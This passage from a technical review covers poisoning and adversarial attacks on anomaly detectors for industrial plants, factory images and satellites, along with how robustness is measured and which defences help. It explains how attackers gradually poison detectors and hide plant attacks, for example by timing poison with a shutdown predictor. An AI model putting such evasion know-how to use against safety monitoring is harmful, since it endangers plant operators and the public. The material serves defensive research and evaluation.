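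Kravchik and Shabtai tried two methods of poisoning the training data. Interpolation starts from a normal sequence and moves halfway to the planned attack. If the new sequence raises an alarm, the method takes a smaller step. Otherwise it adds the sequence to the training data, retrains the detector and continues from there. The other method, back-gradient optimisation, works backwards through the training process to estimate how each change to the poison would affect the final weights.

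Kravchik and Shabtai took ten attacks from the recordings of the SWaT water plant and couldn't hide any of them at full size. They could hide reduced versions of four, but three of these failed once the detector monitored two more related signals, and the fourth failed when they halved the threshold. They concluded that the detector was resilient to all ten attacks.

Later that year, they and Biggio reached nearly the opposite result. They tested interpolation on seven SWaT attacks. It succeeded on six of them whether the detector examined 2, 10, 20 or 30 time steps at once, and on the seventh only when the detector examined 2.

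The two studies differ sharply on an attack that falsely reports a very low level in the first tank. In the earlier study, a detector with four signals, a sequence length of two and a threshold of 0.2 resisted even an attack of size 0.25, on a scale where normal readings span 1. In the later study, a single poisoned sequence hid an attack of size 1.0 from a detector with the same signals, sequence length and threshold.

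Several changes to the experiment could explain this. The earlier study used recordings of real attacks, so the researchers didn't know what the sensor would have shown without the attack. The later one applied the same kinds of manipulation to normal recordings, so the researchers knew the true values and could start poisoning from them. It also trained the detector to a lower reconstruction error, 0.001 instead of 0.01, which may have left more room to add poison without crossing the threshold. The early result therefore seems to reflect a weak version of the attack more than any inherent robustness of autoencoders.

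However, the later result may exaggerate the danger, because four of the seven attacks were tested against a threshold of 0.2, while Kravchik and colleagues found that a threshold as low as 0.05 caused no false alarms on SWaT. The attacks needed more poison at lower thresholds and failed below a certain point.

Kloft and Laskov's proposed protection, halting when false alarms rise, might not have stopped the successful attacks, which caused no false alarms on the validation data. A ball with a fixed radius can't move towards an anomaly without excluding points on the other side, so poisoning it tends to cause false alarms. An autoencoder, however, can learn to accept one more pattern and still reconstruct the old ones.

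### Poisoning a plant that reacts

Controllers in a real plant respond to false sensor readings, which doesn't happen in a recording. They may shut the plant down before the poisoning is complete, or move other readings in ways that set off the detector. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, tested this on a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant.

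In one attack, a sensor overstates the flow of liquid out of a vessel for nearly three hours. The controller closes a valve in response, and liquid builds up behind it. When the false reading stops, the sensor shows the true flow, which is very low, so the controller opens the valve. Liquid rushes into the next vessel and overfills it, which forces the plant to shut down after the tampering has ended.

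To poison the detector before the attack, the researchers trained one model to predict how the other readings would respond and another to predict whether the plant would shut down. They injected poison only when a shutdown looked unlikely, and attacked only when a shutdown looked very likely. Without poisoning, the detector raised 349 alerts during this attack. After five poisoned sequences, it raised 71, all immediately before the shutdown and too late to help. In three other attacks, between four and eleven poisoned sequences reduced the alerts from 276, 73 and 133 to zero.

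All four attacks worked, but the attacker knew the detector completely and could run the simulator as often as they liked. Building the shutdown predictor for each attack took between 518 and 19,537 simulated cases. Someone attacking a real plant would need an accurate simulation of it, or would have to experiment on the plant itself and risk discovery.

Knowledge of the detector seems to matter more for poisoning than for evasion. In tests on artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues designed poisoned data for an autoencoder and used it on a convolutional network. The poisoning failed in all 70 combinations of settings, though it did lower the convolutional network's error on the planned attack. By contrast, Erba and colleagues designed false readings to evade one water-network detector, and these also reduced detection by two other kinds of model.

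Poison transferred better when only the training algorithm changed. In the results table, poison designed for ordinary gradient descent worked on its intended target in 16 settings. It also worked in 13 of those settings when the detector trained with momentum, and in nine when it used the Adam optimiser. The paper's text gives lower transfer rates of 40% and 28%, apparently from counting the 16 successes twice.

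### Making gradual poisoning harder

Lowering the threshold forces an attacker to poison the detector in smaller steps. But too many false alarms put pressure on the operator to raise it, so an attacker could trigger false alarms first and start poisoning once the operator has raised the threshold.

Examining longer sequences also helped in most of the tests, because the poison has to look plausible over more time steps. On SWaT, increasing the length from 1 time step to between 10 and 40 reduced the detector's F1 score only slightly, from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831.

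A more promising idea is to run two detectors with different sequence lengths and raise an alarm if either flags an anomaly. In a test on artificial signals, an attacker needed 8 poisoned sequences to hide a moderately large attack from a detector of length 2, 5 to hide it from a detector of length 22, and 62 to hide it from both together. The attack still succeeded, but the original training set was as long as ten poisoned sequences, so the attacker had to supply about six times as much data as it contained. Limiting how much recent data can enter each round of training would make this very slow. However, the test covered only one pair of detectors, both autoencoders.

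A backdoor is a related kind of poisoning, in which the attacker trains a model to misbehave only when an input contains a chosen trigger. For an anomaly detector, the trigger might be an unusual but harmless pattern in one sensor that makes the detector miss any accompanying anomaly. The attacks by Kravchik and colleagues are narrower, since they prepare the detector to accept one planned attack. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) mentions recent research on backdoors in cyber-physical systems but does not test any backdoors.

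### Anomalies that get in by accident

Training data can also contain anomalies that nobody designed to fool the detector. An engineer might mislabel the start of an attack, or merge an attack recording into an archive of normal data. The 2026 study measured how this kind of contamination affected 11 detectors for SWaT by adding recorded attack data to the normal training set, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the set's original size. The researchers always chose the threshold using clean, labelled data.

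The table shows the F1 score before contamination and the largest drop across all the tests, for nine of the detectors:

| Detector | Clean F1 | Largest drop |
|---|---:|---:|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detection | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | 0.068 |
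| PCA | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histograms | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The five detectors that performed best on clean data had the largest drops in score. When randomly chosen attack data made up 1% of the training set, the nearest-neighbour score fell from 0.848 to about 0.335, and the LSTM autoencoder's from 0.881 to about 0.440. Isolation forest's score did not drop, but it missed about 42% of attack readings even without contamination.

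Nearest-neighbour detectors are vulnerable because they compare each input with individual stored examples. If the training set contains several readings from an attack, new readings from that attack will have close neighbours and get low anomaly scores. PCA and histograms summarise the whole dataset, so a few odd readings have less influence.

The experiment probably exaggerates, perhaps greatly, how much contamination from one attack helps hide a different one. For most of the detectors, the researchers split individual readings at random between the training and test sets, so readings taken seconds apart in the same attack could end up in both. A detector may therefore have learned to accept the same attack it was later tested on.

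PatchCore could have the same weakness in factories, although this study didn't test it. A scratch in one training photograph could make similar scratches look normal. Reducing the memory bank may not remove the scratched patch, because the smaller bank is still meant to cover unusual features.

The study also tested adding only the attack readings closest to the average normal reading. At low levels, this often did less harm than choosing attack readings at random. Adding noise to normal readings had little effect, but the noise was small, at 0.15 times each signal's usual standard deviation.

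None of these methods searches for the most damaging data, so a detector that tolerates them may still be easy to poison deliberately. PCA lost at most 0.045 when the added readings came from ordinary attacks, which tend to differ from normal data in many directions. In the earlier PCA example, the attacker hid an anomaly completely with a similar share of the training data by concentrating all of it in one direction.

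## How is robustness measured, and how do undefended detectors score?

In robustness benchmarks, researchers usually train a detector on clean data, perturb the test inputs with the signed version of PGD, and compare the AUROC on clean inputs with the AUROC after the attack (the attacked AUROC). The attacked AUROC depends heavily on which inputs they perturb.

### AUROC under attack

Take two normal inputs that score 0.2 and 0.4, and two anomalies that score 0.6 and 0.8. AUROC is then the share of the four normal–anomaly pairs in which the anomaly scores higher. Suppose an attacker can move any score by 0.3:

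| Inputs attacked | Normal scores | Anomaly scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---:|
| None | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Anomalies only | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Normal inputs only | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.125 |

Attacking only the anomalies puts one pair in the wrong order, 0.3 against 0.4. Attacking both groups moves their scores toward each other and leaves no pair in the right order. One pair is tied at 0.5, which counts as half a pair out of four.

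An AUROC below 0.5 means that normal inputs usually score higher than anomalies. Reversing the detector's decisions doesn't fix this under attack, as it would without an attacker. The reversed detector would raise alarms on unperturbed normal inputs, and an attacker who knew about the change would reverse the attack. The worst AUROC under attack is therefore 0 rather than 0.5.

Two-sided testing is a useful stress test, but it doesn't reflect how most attackers behave. For example, someone who wants a cracked part to pass inspection has no reason to perturb the good parts.

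As with clean data, neither a one-sided nor a two-sided AUROC shows which errors a detector makes at its threshold. Without an attack, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.55 both separate the four inputs perfectly. Under the two-sided attack, the AUROC is 0.125 whichever threshold is used, but a threshold of 0.5 misses one anomaly and flags both normal inputs, while a threshold of 0.55 misses both anomalies and flags one normal input.

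A one-sided AUROC can stay perfect when every anomaly evades detection. Suppose every normal input scores 0.4, every anomaly scores 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5. An attacker who lowers the anomalies' scores to 0.45 gets all of them past the detector, but the AUROC stays at 1.0 because every anomaly still scores higher than every normal input.

A developer who plans to deploy a detector therefore needs two error rates at a threshold τ that was fixed before the attack:

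$$\text{miss rate} = \Pr\left[s(x_{\text{anomalous}}+\delta) < \tau\right], \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \Pr\left[s(x_{\text{normal}}+\delta) \ge \tau\right]$$

Here δ is the perturbation the attacker chose for that input. Setting δ to zero in one of the two formulas gives the ordinary error rate for the group that the attacker does not perturb.

Some papers report error rates at a threshold chosen after the attack. Mirzaei and colleagues, for example, give the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies. On MVTec AD, an attack raised this rate from 41.6% to 99.7% for Transformaly, a detector that relies on features from a pretrained network. Catching 95% of the perturbed defects would therefore mean flagging almost every perturbed good part. But an operator would have set the threshold before the attack, and would see a different mix of misses and false alarms.

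### Image detectors without a defence

Mirzaei and colleagues tested existing detectors alongside COBRA, a robust detector of their own. They attacked normal and defective images alike, running PGD on the anomaly score for 1,000 steps from ten random starting points. On MVTec AD they set ε at 2/255. In *PatchGuard*, Nafez and colleagues also used 1,000 steps but set ε at 8/255. The table gives AUROC in per cent for detectors without adversarial training:

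| Detector | No attack | ε = 2/255 (Mirzaei and colleagues) | ε = 8/255 (Nafez and colleagues) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PatchCore | 99.1 | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| ReContrast | 99.5 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| DRÆM | 98.0 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| Transformaly | 88.5 | 2.2 | – |
| SimpleNet | 99.6 | – | 2.3 |
| GLASS | 99.9 | – | 6.7 |
| GLAD | 99.3 | – | 11.8 |
| GeneralAD | 99.2 | – | 13.7 |

PatchCore stores normal features, ReContrast reconstructs them, and DRÆM and GLASS train on artificial defects. None of these approaches protected a detector. Under attack at 2/255, PatchCore's scores ranged from 0.0% on screws to 18.4% on carpet, although it had scored at least 98% on both without an attack.

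Scoring well on clean data did not help detectors withstand attacks on ten other image datasets either. Deep SVDD averaged 67.3% without an attack and Transformaly 88.1%, but both averaged 4.1% under attack.

These figures show that small perturbations can reverse the order of nearly all pairs of normal and anomalous images. Because the figures are two-sided, they don't show how often an attacker could get a defective part past a detector with a fixed threshold. The two papers share several authors, so they don't independently confirm each other.

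### Detectors built on vision foundation models

A foundation model is a large network that developers train once on broad data and then reuse for many tasks. AnomalyDINO uses one called DINOv2 to extract features from image patches, and compares them with stored features from as few as one normal image. It measures each patch's distance to its nearest stored feature, and the image's score is the average of the largest 1% of these distances. The method needs no training on the product, so it suits a factory that has only a handful of photographs.

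In *Towards Adversarial Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification in DINOv2-based Few-Shot Anomaly Detection* (October 2025), Khan and Krawczyk attacked AnomalyDINO with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 8/255. They trained a linear classifier on the DINOv2 features to separate normal patches from defective ones, and used its gradient to perturb the images. They then scored the perturbed images with AnomalyDINO alone.

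With four normal images per category, attacks lowered AUROC from 97.55% to 59.68% on MVTec AD and from 91.22% to 52.16% on VisA, another set of industrial images. Increasing the number of normal images from one to sixteen raised the clean AUROC on MVTec AD from 96.52% to 98.29%, but the attacked AUROC stayed at about 61%.

AnomalyDINO's 60% and PatchCore's 7% don't show that AnomalyDINO is more robust, because the two detectors faced different attacks. The attack on PatchCore took 1,000 steps, while the one on AnomalyDINO took a single step that followed the gradient of a different model. Khan and Krawczyk name both the single step and the use of another model's gradient as limitations. Their later twenty-step attack did more damage, pushing AUROC below 50%.

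The same experiment shows how a threshold chosen after the attack can hide the damage. Khan and Krawczyk also report the highest F1 score that any threshold achieves. With four normal images, the attack lowered this score only from 97.04% to 84.48% on MVTec AD. But 73% of MVTec AD's test images are defective, so a detector that flagged every image would score about 84%, almost as high as the attacked detector.

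### Time-series detectors

*Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tariq, Le and Woo, 2022) was an early study of adversarial attacks on several time-series detectors. Tariq and colleagues believed they were the first to demonstrate this vulnerability, although Erba and colleagues had hidden attacks from a water-network detector two years earlier. They standardised the data and set ε at 0.1, so the attacker could change each reading by up to a tenth of a standard deviation.

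The researchers' targets included MSCRED, an autoencoder, and MTAD-GAT, a graph neural network that combines forecasting with reconstruction. The table gives F1 scores. For the black-box attack, the researchers generated the perturbations using a simpler model of a similar kind.

| Detector and data | No attack | Fast gradient sign | PGD, 40 steps | PGD, black-box |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MSCRED, synthetic | 0.890 | 0.493 | 0.492 | 0.655 |
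| MTAD-GAT, Mars rover | 0.950 | 0.719 | 0.687 | 0.727 |
| MTAD-GAT, soil-moisture satellite | 0.894 | 0.804 | 0.775 | 0.815 |
| MTAD-GAT, servers | 0.999 | 0.803 | 0.665 | 0.749 |

The third target, CLMPPCA, was monitoring the KOMPSAT-5 satellite for the Korean Aerospace Research Institute. It raises an alarm when its prediction error gets too large. PGD multiplied this error by 5 to 42, depending on the satellite's subsystem, and the black-box version by 2 to 26. When Tariq and colleagues reported the problem, CLMPPCA's developers reproduced the attack on the deployed system. When the paper appeared, the system was offline while the developers looked for a defence.

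The study set MSCRED's threshold from its training data and kept it fixed during the attack, which is a strength. However, the results mainly concern false alarms. Tariq and colleagues also tried to test evasion, but their attacks seem to have increased the models' errors on every input, which makes an anomaly look more anomalous. They describe MSCRED and CLMPPCA as scoring everything above the threshold.

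MSCRED's F1 scores are also hard to reconcile with that description. With 1.1% of the data anomalous, a detector that flags everything has a recall of 1, a precision of about 0.01 and an F1 score of about 0.02. The paper reports a recall of 0.500 and a precision of 0.485 under PGD. Averaging over the normal and anomalous classes would explain the recall but not the precision. The rise in CLMPPCA's prediction error is therefore clearer evidence than MSCRED's F1 scores.

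Later studies test newer models and settings. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) attacks six general-purpose forecasting models with 300 steps of PGD, but measures forecasting error, not detection. *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) compares attacks on centrally trained detectors with attacks on detectors trained by federated learning, in which participants build a shared model without pooling their data.

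### What a sound evaluation needs

A successful attack proves that a detector is vulnerable, provided that the perturbation stays within the budget and the anomaly stays an anomaly. The near-zero scores of undefended detectors are therefore fairly safe evidence of vulnerability. A high score under attack is much weaker evidence of robustness, especially if the attack was weak, because a better one might succeed.

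A robustness test should attack the detector's final score. A detector may compute several quantities before that score, and an attack on an intermediate quantity can fail even when the detector is easy to fool. COBRA, for example, trains partly as a classifier but scores an image by its similarity to the closest normal training image. An attack on the classifier's output might leave that similarity largely unchanged, so Mirzaei and colleagues rightly attacked the similarity score.

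Standard attack software may need changes for the same reason. One of the losses in AutoAttack, the usual test for classifiers, requires a model with at least three outputs, but an anomaly detector outputs a single score. Mirzaei and colleagues replaced that part with PGD.

**Adapt the attack to the defence.** Khan and Krawczyk suggest a way to notice attacks on AnomalyDINO. They convert its score into a probability p that the image is anomalous, then calculate the entropy, which measures how uncertain that probability is:

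$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

With one normal image per category, the average entropy on MVTec AD was 0.12 for clean images and 0.49 for attacked ones, so a system could flag images with high entropy. But the attacker in this test wasn't trying to keep the entropy low. Entropy peaks at 0.69 when p is 0.5 and falls as p approaches 0 or 1. An attack that lowers a defective image's p from 0.95 to 0.5 therefore raises the entropy, but one that lowers it to 0.05 leaves the entropy unchanged. A stronger attack could therefore evade both the detector and the entropy check, and testing for this requires an adaptive attack.

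**Robustness tests need enough attack steps and restarts.** On the server data, 40 steps of PGD reduced MTAD-GAT's F1 score to 0.665, compared with 0.803 for a single gradient step. To check that there are enough steps, testers can keep doubling the number until the result stops getting worse. Restarting from several random points and keeping the most damaging perturbation guards against an attack that gets stuck.

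It also helps to run more than one kind of attack, because a single attack can make a detector look much more robust than it is. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, PGD reduced Deep SVDD's AUROC from 94.5% to 7.9%, while a second attack, which the paper calls AutoAttack in one place and Adaptive AutoAttack in another, left it at 48.1%.

A realistic perturbation budget depends on what the attacker can change. The conventional budget of 8/255 doesn't describe what someone could do to a factory camera. An attacker who can edit the digital image may have no reason to stop at 8/255, while one who can only mark the part or change the lighting can't adjust each pixel separately. For sensors, a change of a tenth of a standard deviation may be well within normal noise on one channel and physically impossible on another.

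Reporting results for several budgets avoids relying on one arbitrary number. It also helps check the attack. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the strongest attack at 8/255 must do at least as much damage as the strongest attack at 2/255. In the table above, however, DRÆM scores higher at the larger budget (5.1%) than at the smaller one (1.3%). These figures come from different papers, which may have used slightly different models or attacks, and both are so low that the difference hardly matters. But it suggests that such scores are accurate only to within a few points.

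### Scores that rise under attack

The attacker may also leave an input unchanged. The set S of permitted perturbations always includes zero, so

$$\max_{\delta \in S} s(x+\delta) \;\ge\; s(x) \;\ge\; \min_{\delta \in S} s(x+\delta)$$

The strongest attack never lowers a normal input's score or raises an anomaly's, so it can't correct a pair the detector ranked wrongly. Attacked AUROC should therefore never exceed clean AUROC. The same holds for even a weak attack if it keeps the original input whenever a perturbation doesn't help.

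Some of COBRA's results break the rule because the scores are higher under attack. On MVTec AD's carpet images, AUROC rises from 60.7% without an attack to 84.9% under PGD. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the average rises from 92.8% to 96.4%, and when CIFAR-10 photographs are normal and MNIST digits are the anomalies, it rises from 80.8% to 85.8%.

The MNIST result is unlikely to be due to chance. Over five runs, the standard deviation was 0.47 points for the clean score and 0.86 for the attacked score, both much smaller than the 3.6-point gap between them. Most of the gap comes from the digit 1, where the clean AUROC is 39.9% and the attacked AUROC is 99.3%.

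A simple misprint is also an unlikely explanation for the strange entries for carpet and the digit 1, because the averages for MVTec AD and MNIST match them. Any mistake in those entries must have come before the averages were calculated. The paper does contain at least one misprint, a clean AUROC of 793.7% for a class in another dataset, but that dataset's average is correct if the intended figure was 93.7%.

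The clean scores may be wrong. COBRA's clean AUROC is 39.9% on the digit 1 and 60.7% on one MVTec AD texture, but at least 95.6% on each of the other nine digits and at least 96.4% on each of the other four textures. Under three different attacks, its AUROC on the digit 1 was above 98%, much like the results for the other digits. If the clean scores are wrong, perhaps because the clean and attacked tests used different versions of the model, the attacked scores could still be right.

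The other possibility is that the attack was faulty. If it moved anomaly scores in the wrong direction for some categories, it would have improved the detector's ranking instead of damaging it. The reported results under attack would then be too high, possibly even in categories where no error is visible. A category that fell from 95% to 90% would look normal in the table, even if a working attack would have reduced it to 40%.

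The published tables don't show which of these explanations is right. Replacing carpet's attacked score with its clean score lowers COBRA's attacked average on MVTec AD only from 75.1% to 73.5%, but this corrects only the error visible in the tables. The undefended detectors' scores are less of a concern because the attack plainly worked on them. Mirzaei and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could repeat the COBRA tests with an attack that keeps the original image unless a perturbation makes the detector do worse on it.

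## Do defences built for classifiers protect detectors?

Small perturbations can reverse an undefended detector's ranking of normal inputs and anomalies. In 2021, Lo and colleagues tested whether defences that work for classifiers also protect detectors, and found that they helped only partly on simple images and hardly at all on photographs of industrial products.

### Five classifier defences on an autoencoder

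Lo and colleagues mainly attacked a small autoencoder that used reconstruction error as its anomaly score. They tested it on five datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, MVTec AD and ShanghaiTech, a collection of surveillance videos. Their eight attacks included PGD, two adaptive attacks on their own defence, a black-box attack, and one that alters only a one-pixel frame around the image.

Of the five defences borrowed from classifiers, the first is ordinary adversarial training, and three others add to it. Feature denoising smooths the network's internal features to remove traces of the perturbation. Smooth activations replace the sharp corner in ReLU with a curve. The rotation task makes the network also predict how far an image has been turned. The fifth defence, self-supervised purification, adjusts each input before the detector scores it, guided by a similar rotation task. It doesn't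 use adversarial training.

The table gives the average AUROC when PGD perturbs both normal inputs and anomalies. The perturbation budget is in brackets.

| Defence | MNIST (25/255) | Fashion-MNIST (16/255) | CIFAR-10 (8/255) | MVTec AD (2/255) | ShanghaiTech (8/255) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None, without an attack | 0.964 | 0.892 | 0.550 | 0.667 | 0.523 |
| None | 0.051 | 0.088 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.034 |
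| Adversarial training | 0.357 | 0.368 | 0.145 | 0.053 | 0.168 |
| Feature denoising | 0.366 | 0.379 | 0.147 | 0.061 | 0.189 |
| Smooth activations | 0.295 | 0.306 | 0.141 | 0.029 | 0.110 |
| Rotation task | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.139 | 0.050 | 0.163 |
| Self-supervised purification | 0.504 | 0.475 | 0.131 | 0.092 | 0.002 |

Even the best result, 0.504 on MNIST, is no better than random scoring. The averages also hide large differences between digits. With adversarial training, AUROC under attack was 0.959 when the normal digit was 1 and 0.033 when it was 8.

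The same defences do work on classifiers. Lo and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and attacked it with the same budget of 8/255. PGD reduced its accuracy from 94.0% to zero, but with adversarial training its accuracy under attack was 51.2%. That is far better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, whereas the defended detector's AUROC of 0.145 is far worse than the 0.5 expected by chance.

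CIFAR-10 is a poor test, however, because the detector's AUROC on it was only 0.550 before the attack. MVTec AD has a similar problem, since the detector reached only 0.667 on clean images, while detectors such as PatchCore now exceed 0.99. Lo and colleagues had shrunk every image to 32 × 32 pixels, which would erase many small defects. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST give better evidence because the detector worked well on both before the attack.

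Adversarial training also made the detector slightly more vulnerable to black-box attacks. On MNIST, perturbations designed using a different model lowered AUROC to 0.790 for the undefended detector and to 0.691 for the adversarially trained one. Lo and colleagues note that classifiers show the same effect.

### Practising for only one of the two attacks

The likeliest reason for the poor results is the missing class. When all the training data are normal, adversarial training solves

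$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\,\text{normal}}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} s_\theta(x+\delta)\right]$$

The attacker raises the score of a normal input as far as the budget allows, and the network learns to keep even that score low. This is practice against induced false alarms. To practise against evasion too, training would need a second term, which rewards the network for keeping the scores of attacked anomalies high:

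$$-\;\mathbb{E}_{x\,\text{anomalous}}\left[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} s_\theta(x+\delta)\right]$$

A developer with no anomalies to train on can't compute this term. Without it, a network can achieve the best possible training result by giving every input a score of zero, for example by copying each input perfectly. Ordinary training on normal data has the same flaw, but adversarial training may make it worse because it also lowers scores in a region around every normal example, which could make anomalies close to that region easier to hide.

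To see which attack the training helped with, Lo and colleagues perturbed normal inputs and anomalies separately:

| Dataset | Inputs attacked | No defence | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MNIST | Normal | 0.167 | 0.745 |
| MNIST | Anomalies | 0.939 | 0.753 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Normal | 0.284 | 0.656 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Anomalies | 0.788 | 0.677 |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 0.111 | 0.309 |
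| CIFAR-10 | Anomalies | 0.332 | 0.328 |

Adversarial training greatly improved detection when the attacker perturbed normal inputs, but when the attacker perturbed anomalies, it made detection worse on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and hardly changed it on CIFAR-10. Lo and colleagues say that such defences overfit to perturbed normal data. AUROC on clean MNIST images fell only from 0.964 to 0.961, so the network hadn't simply learned to copy every input.

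A two-sided AUROC can therefore improve even if evasion stays as easy as before. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, a normal input scores 0.2, an anomaly scores 0.8, and an attacker can move both scores by 0.4. The normal input rises to 0.6 and the anomaly falls to 0.4, so their order reverses. Now suppose adversarial training limits the normal input's rise to 0.1. It scores 0.3, and AUROC goes from 0 to 1, but the anomaly still scores 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the detector misses it.

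Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2020) argued in *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact* that defences designed for classifiers often can't be used on unsupervised detectors. Lo and colleagues took this to rule out adversarial training, and replied that it does apply because a developer can perturb the normal data. Both positions fit the results. Adversarial training on normal data is possible and protects against false alarms, but a factory concerned only about hidden defects may be better off without it.

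### Is the missing class the whole explanation?

The autoencoder may also have been too small. Its encoder had four convolutional layers, while the classifier that adversarial training protected was a ResNet-18, a much larger network. The comparison therefore changed the model as well as the task.

Later tests suggest that network size isn't the main problem. Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, applied adversarial training to FastFlow and CFA, two modern detectors built on large pretrained networks. They used BTAD, a dataset of three industrial products, with a budget of 2/255. Adversarial training made FastFlow more vulnerable, lowering its AUROC under attack from 11.7% to 4.9%. It raised CFA's from 15.2% to 26.4%, but CFA's AUROC on clean images fell from 94.3% to 88.4%. Three products are too few for precise estimates,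 but using larger networks clearly didn't make the defence effective.

The training loss seems to matter more. Lo and colleagues repeated their tests on seven detectors that used the same basic autoencoder but trained it differently. With adversarial training, their AUROC on MNIST under PGD ranged from 0.312 to 0.582. All seven were trained without anomalies, so other differences in training nearly doubled the score.

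Mirzaei and colleagues tested both explanations by removing parts of COBRA, which trains on normal images and artificial anomalies. On MVTec AD, the full version had an AUROC of 75.1% under attack. This fell to 40.4% when they kept the artificial anomalies but used only an ordinary classification loss, and to 10.8% when they removed the artificial anomalies. The second change didn't test the missing class on its own. COBRA's loss compares each normal image with an artificial anomaly made by distorting it, so removing the anomalies also meant changing the loss.

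The effect of removing the artificial anomalies also varied greatly between datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, the version without them still scored 71.7% under attack, compared with 89.6% for the full version. A detector that trains only on normal data can therefore keep much of its ranking ability on some kinds of image. Unexplained errors in some of COBRA's other scores make the size of these effects uncertain, but the results suggest that both the missing class and the loss matter.

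When real examples of attacks are available, adversarial training can train the detector directly on evasive versions of them. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* covers network intrusion models with labelled attacks.

 

In this 2026 paper, retraining those models on three labelled groups (normal traffic, ordinary attacks and perturbed attacks) reduced the average success rate of evasion attempts from 0.56 to 0.25. Balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, rose only from 0.79 to 0.82, and the benefit depended on which attacks the training included.

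Elnawawy and colleagues train detectors to find tampered medical data, and add adversarial examples to the training data without labelling them as anomalies. Differences between patients can obscure signs of tampering, so the researchers use only data from patients who are less vulnerable to attack. Training on normal data from those patients alone would make a detector accept too narrow a range of data as normal, and the adversarial examples widen that range enough to prevent this. This method improved average recall by 16.2% in black-box tests and 3.93% in white-box tests compared with training on all patients' data. The two methods differ in both patients and adversarial examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much the adversarial examples contributed.

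### Defences designed for autoencoders

Researchers have also designed defences around the way autoencoders detect anomalies. In an early example, *ARAE* (adversarially robust autoencoder, 2020), Salehi, Arya and colleagues mainly aimed to improve detection on clean data. They argue that an ordinary autoencoder rebuilds anomalies too well because it relies on generic details that normal and anomalous images share. They use adversarial training to make the autoencoder learn features specific to normal data.

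The attack in this training targets the code that the encoder e produces, instead of the anomaly score. It looks for the perturbation δ* within the budget that moves the code furthest. The network then minimises

$$\lVert x - d(e(x+\delta^*)) \rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert e(x+\delta^*) - e(x) \rVert^2$$

where d is the decoder and γ is 0.1. The first term asks the network to rebuild the clean image from the perturbed one. Copying the input no longer gives a perfect result, because the copy would include the perturbation. The second term keeps the two codes close together. In one example, a network trained this way on the digit 8 turned a 1 into an 8, which gives the 1 a large reconstruction error.

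ARAE improved detection on unperturbed images. On MNIST, its average AUROC was 97.5%, compared with 95.9% for a similar autoencoder trained with random noise. The evidence for robustness was much weaker, because Salehi and colleagues perturbed only normal images, all of the digit 8. With a perturbation budget of 0.1 on pixel values from 0 to 1, ARAE's AUROC was 76%, while a rival autoencoder's was 17%.

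Lo and colleagues then attacked ARAE on all ten digits with almost the same budget, perturbing both normal inputs and anomalies. ARAE's average AUROC was 0.133, not much better than the plain autoencoder's 0.051. They also found that the earlier attack increased the wrong difference, the one between the reconstruction and the original clean image. A deployed detector has no access to the clean image, so it compares the reconstruction with the perturbed input. Against an adversarially trained autoencoder, an attack on the wrong difference left AUROC at 0.863, while an attack on the actual score reduced it to 0.357.

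#### Searching for a better reconstruction

Goodge and colleagues considered the opposite threat, an attacker who disguises anomalies in an industrial plant. They designed the approximate projection autoencoder (APAE) to make the reconstruction less sensitive to small changes in the input.

Let M be the set of everything the decoder can output, and suppose the detector could always find the point f(x) in M that is closest to the input x. The reconstruction error would then be the distance from x to M. If an attacker moves the input by δ, then

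$$\lVert x - f(x) \rVert \le \lVert x - f(x+\delta) \rVert \le \lVert \delta \rVert + \lVert (x+\delta) - f(x+\delta) \rVert$$

The first step holds because f(x) is the closest point in M to x, and the second follows from the triangle inequality. So an attacker who moves an anomaly by a distance of 0.1 can't reduce its error by more than 0.1. An ordinary autoencoder has no such limit, because a tiny change to the input can cause a large change in the code.

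Finding the closest point exactly isn't practical, so APAE starts from the encoder's code and adjusts it by gradient descent to reduce the reconstruction error. The descent may stop at a point that isn't the closest, so the limit no longer strictly holds. Even an exact search wouldn't help with an anomaly that the decoder can reproduce, because the anomaly's distance to M is zero.

APAE's second component, feature weighting, divides each feature's error by its typical error. This keeps a noisy sensor that the network always predicts badly from dominating the score. The weighting mainly improves detection and doesn't necessarily make the detector more robust by itself.

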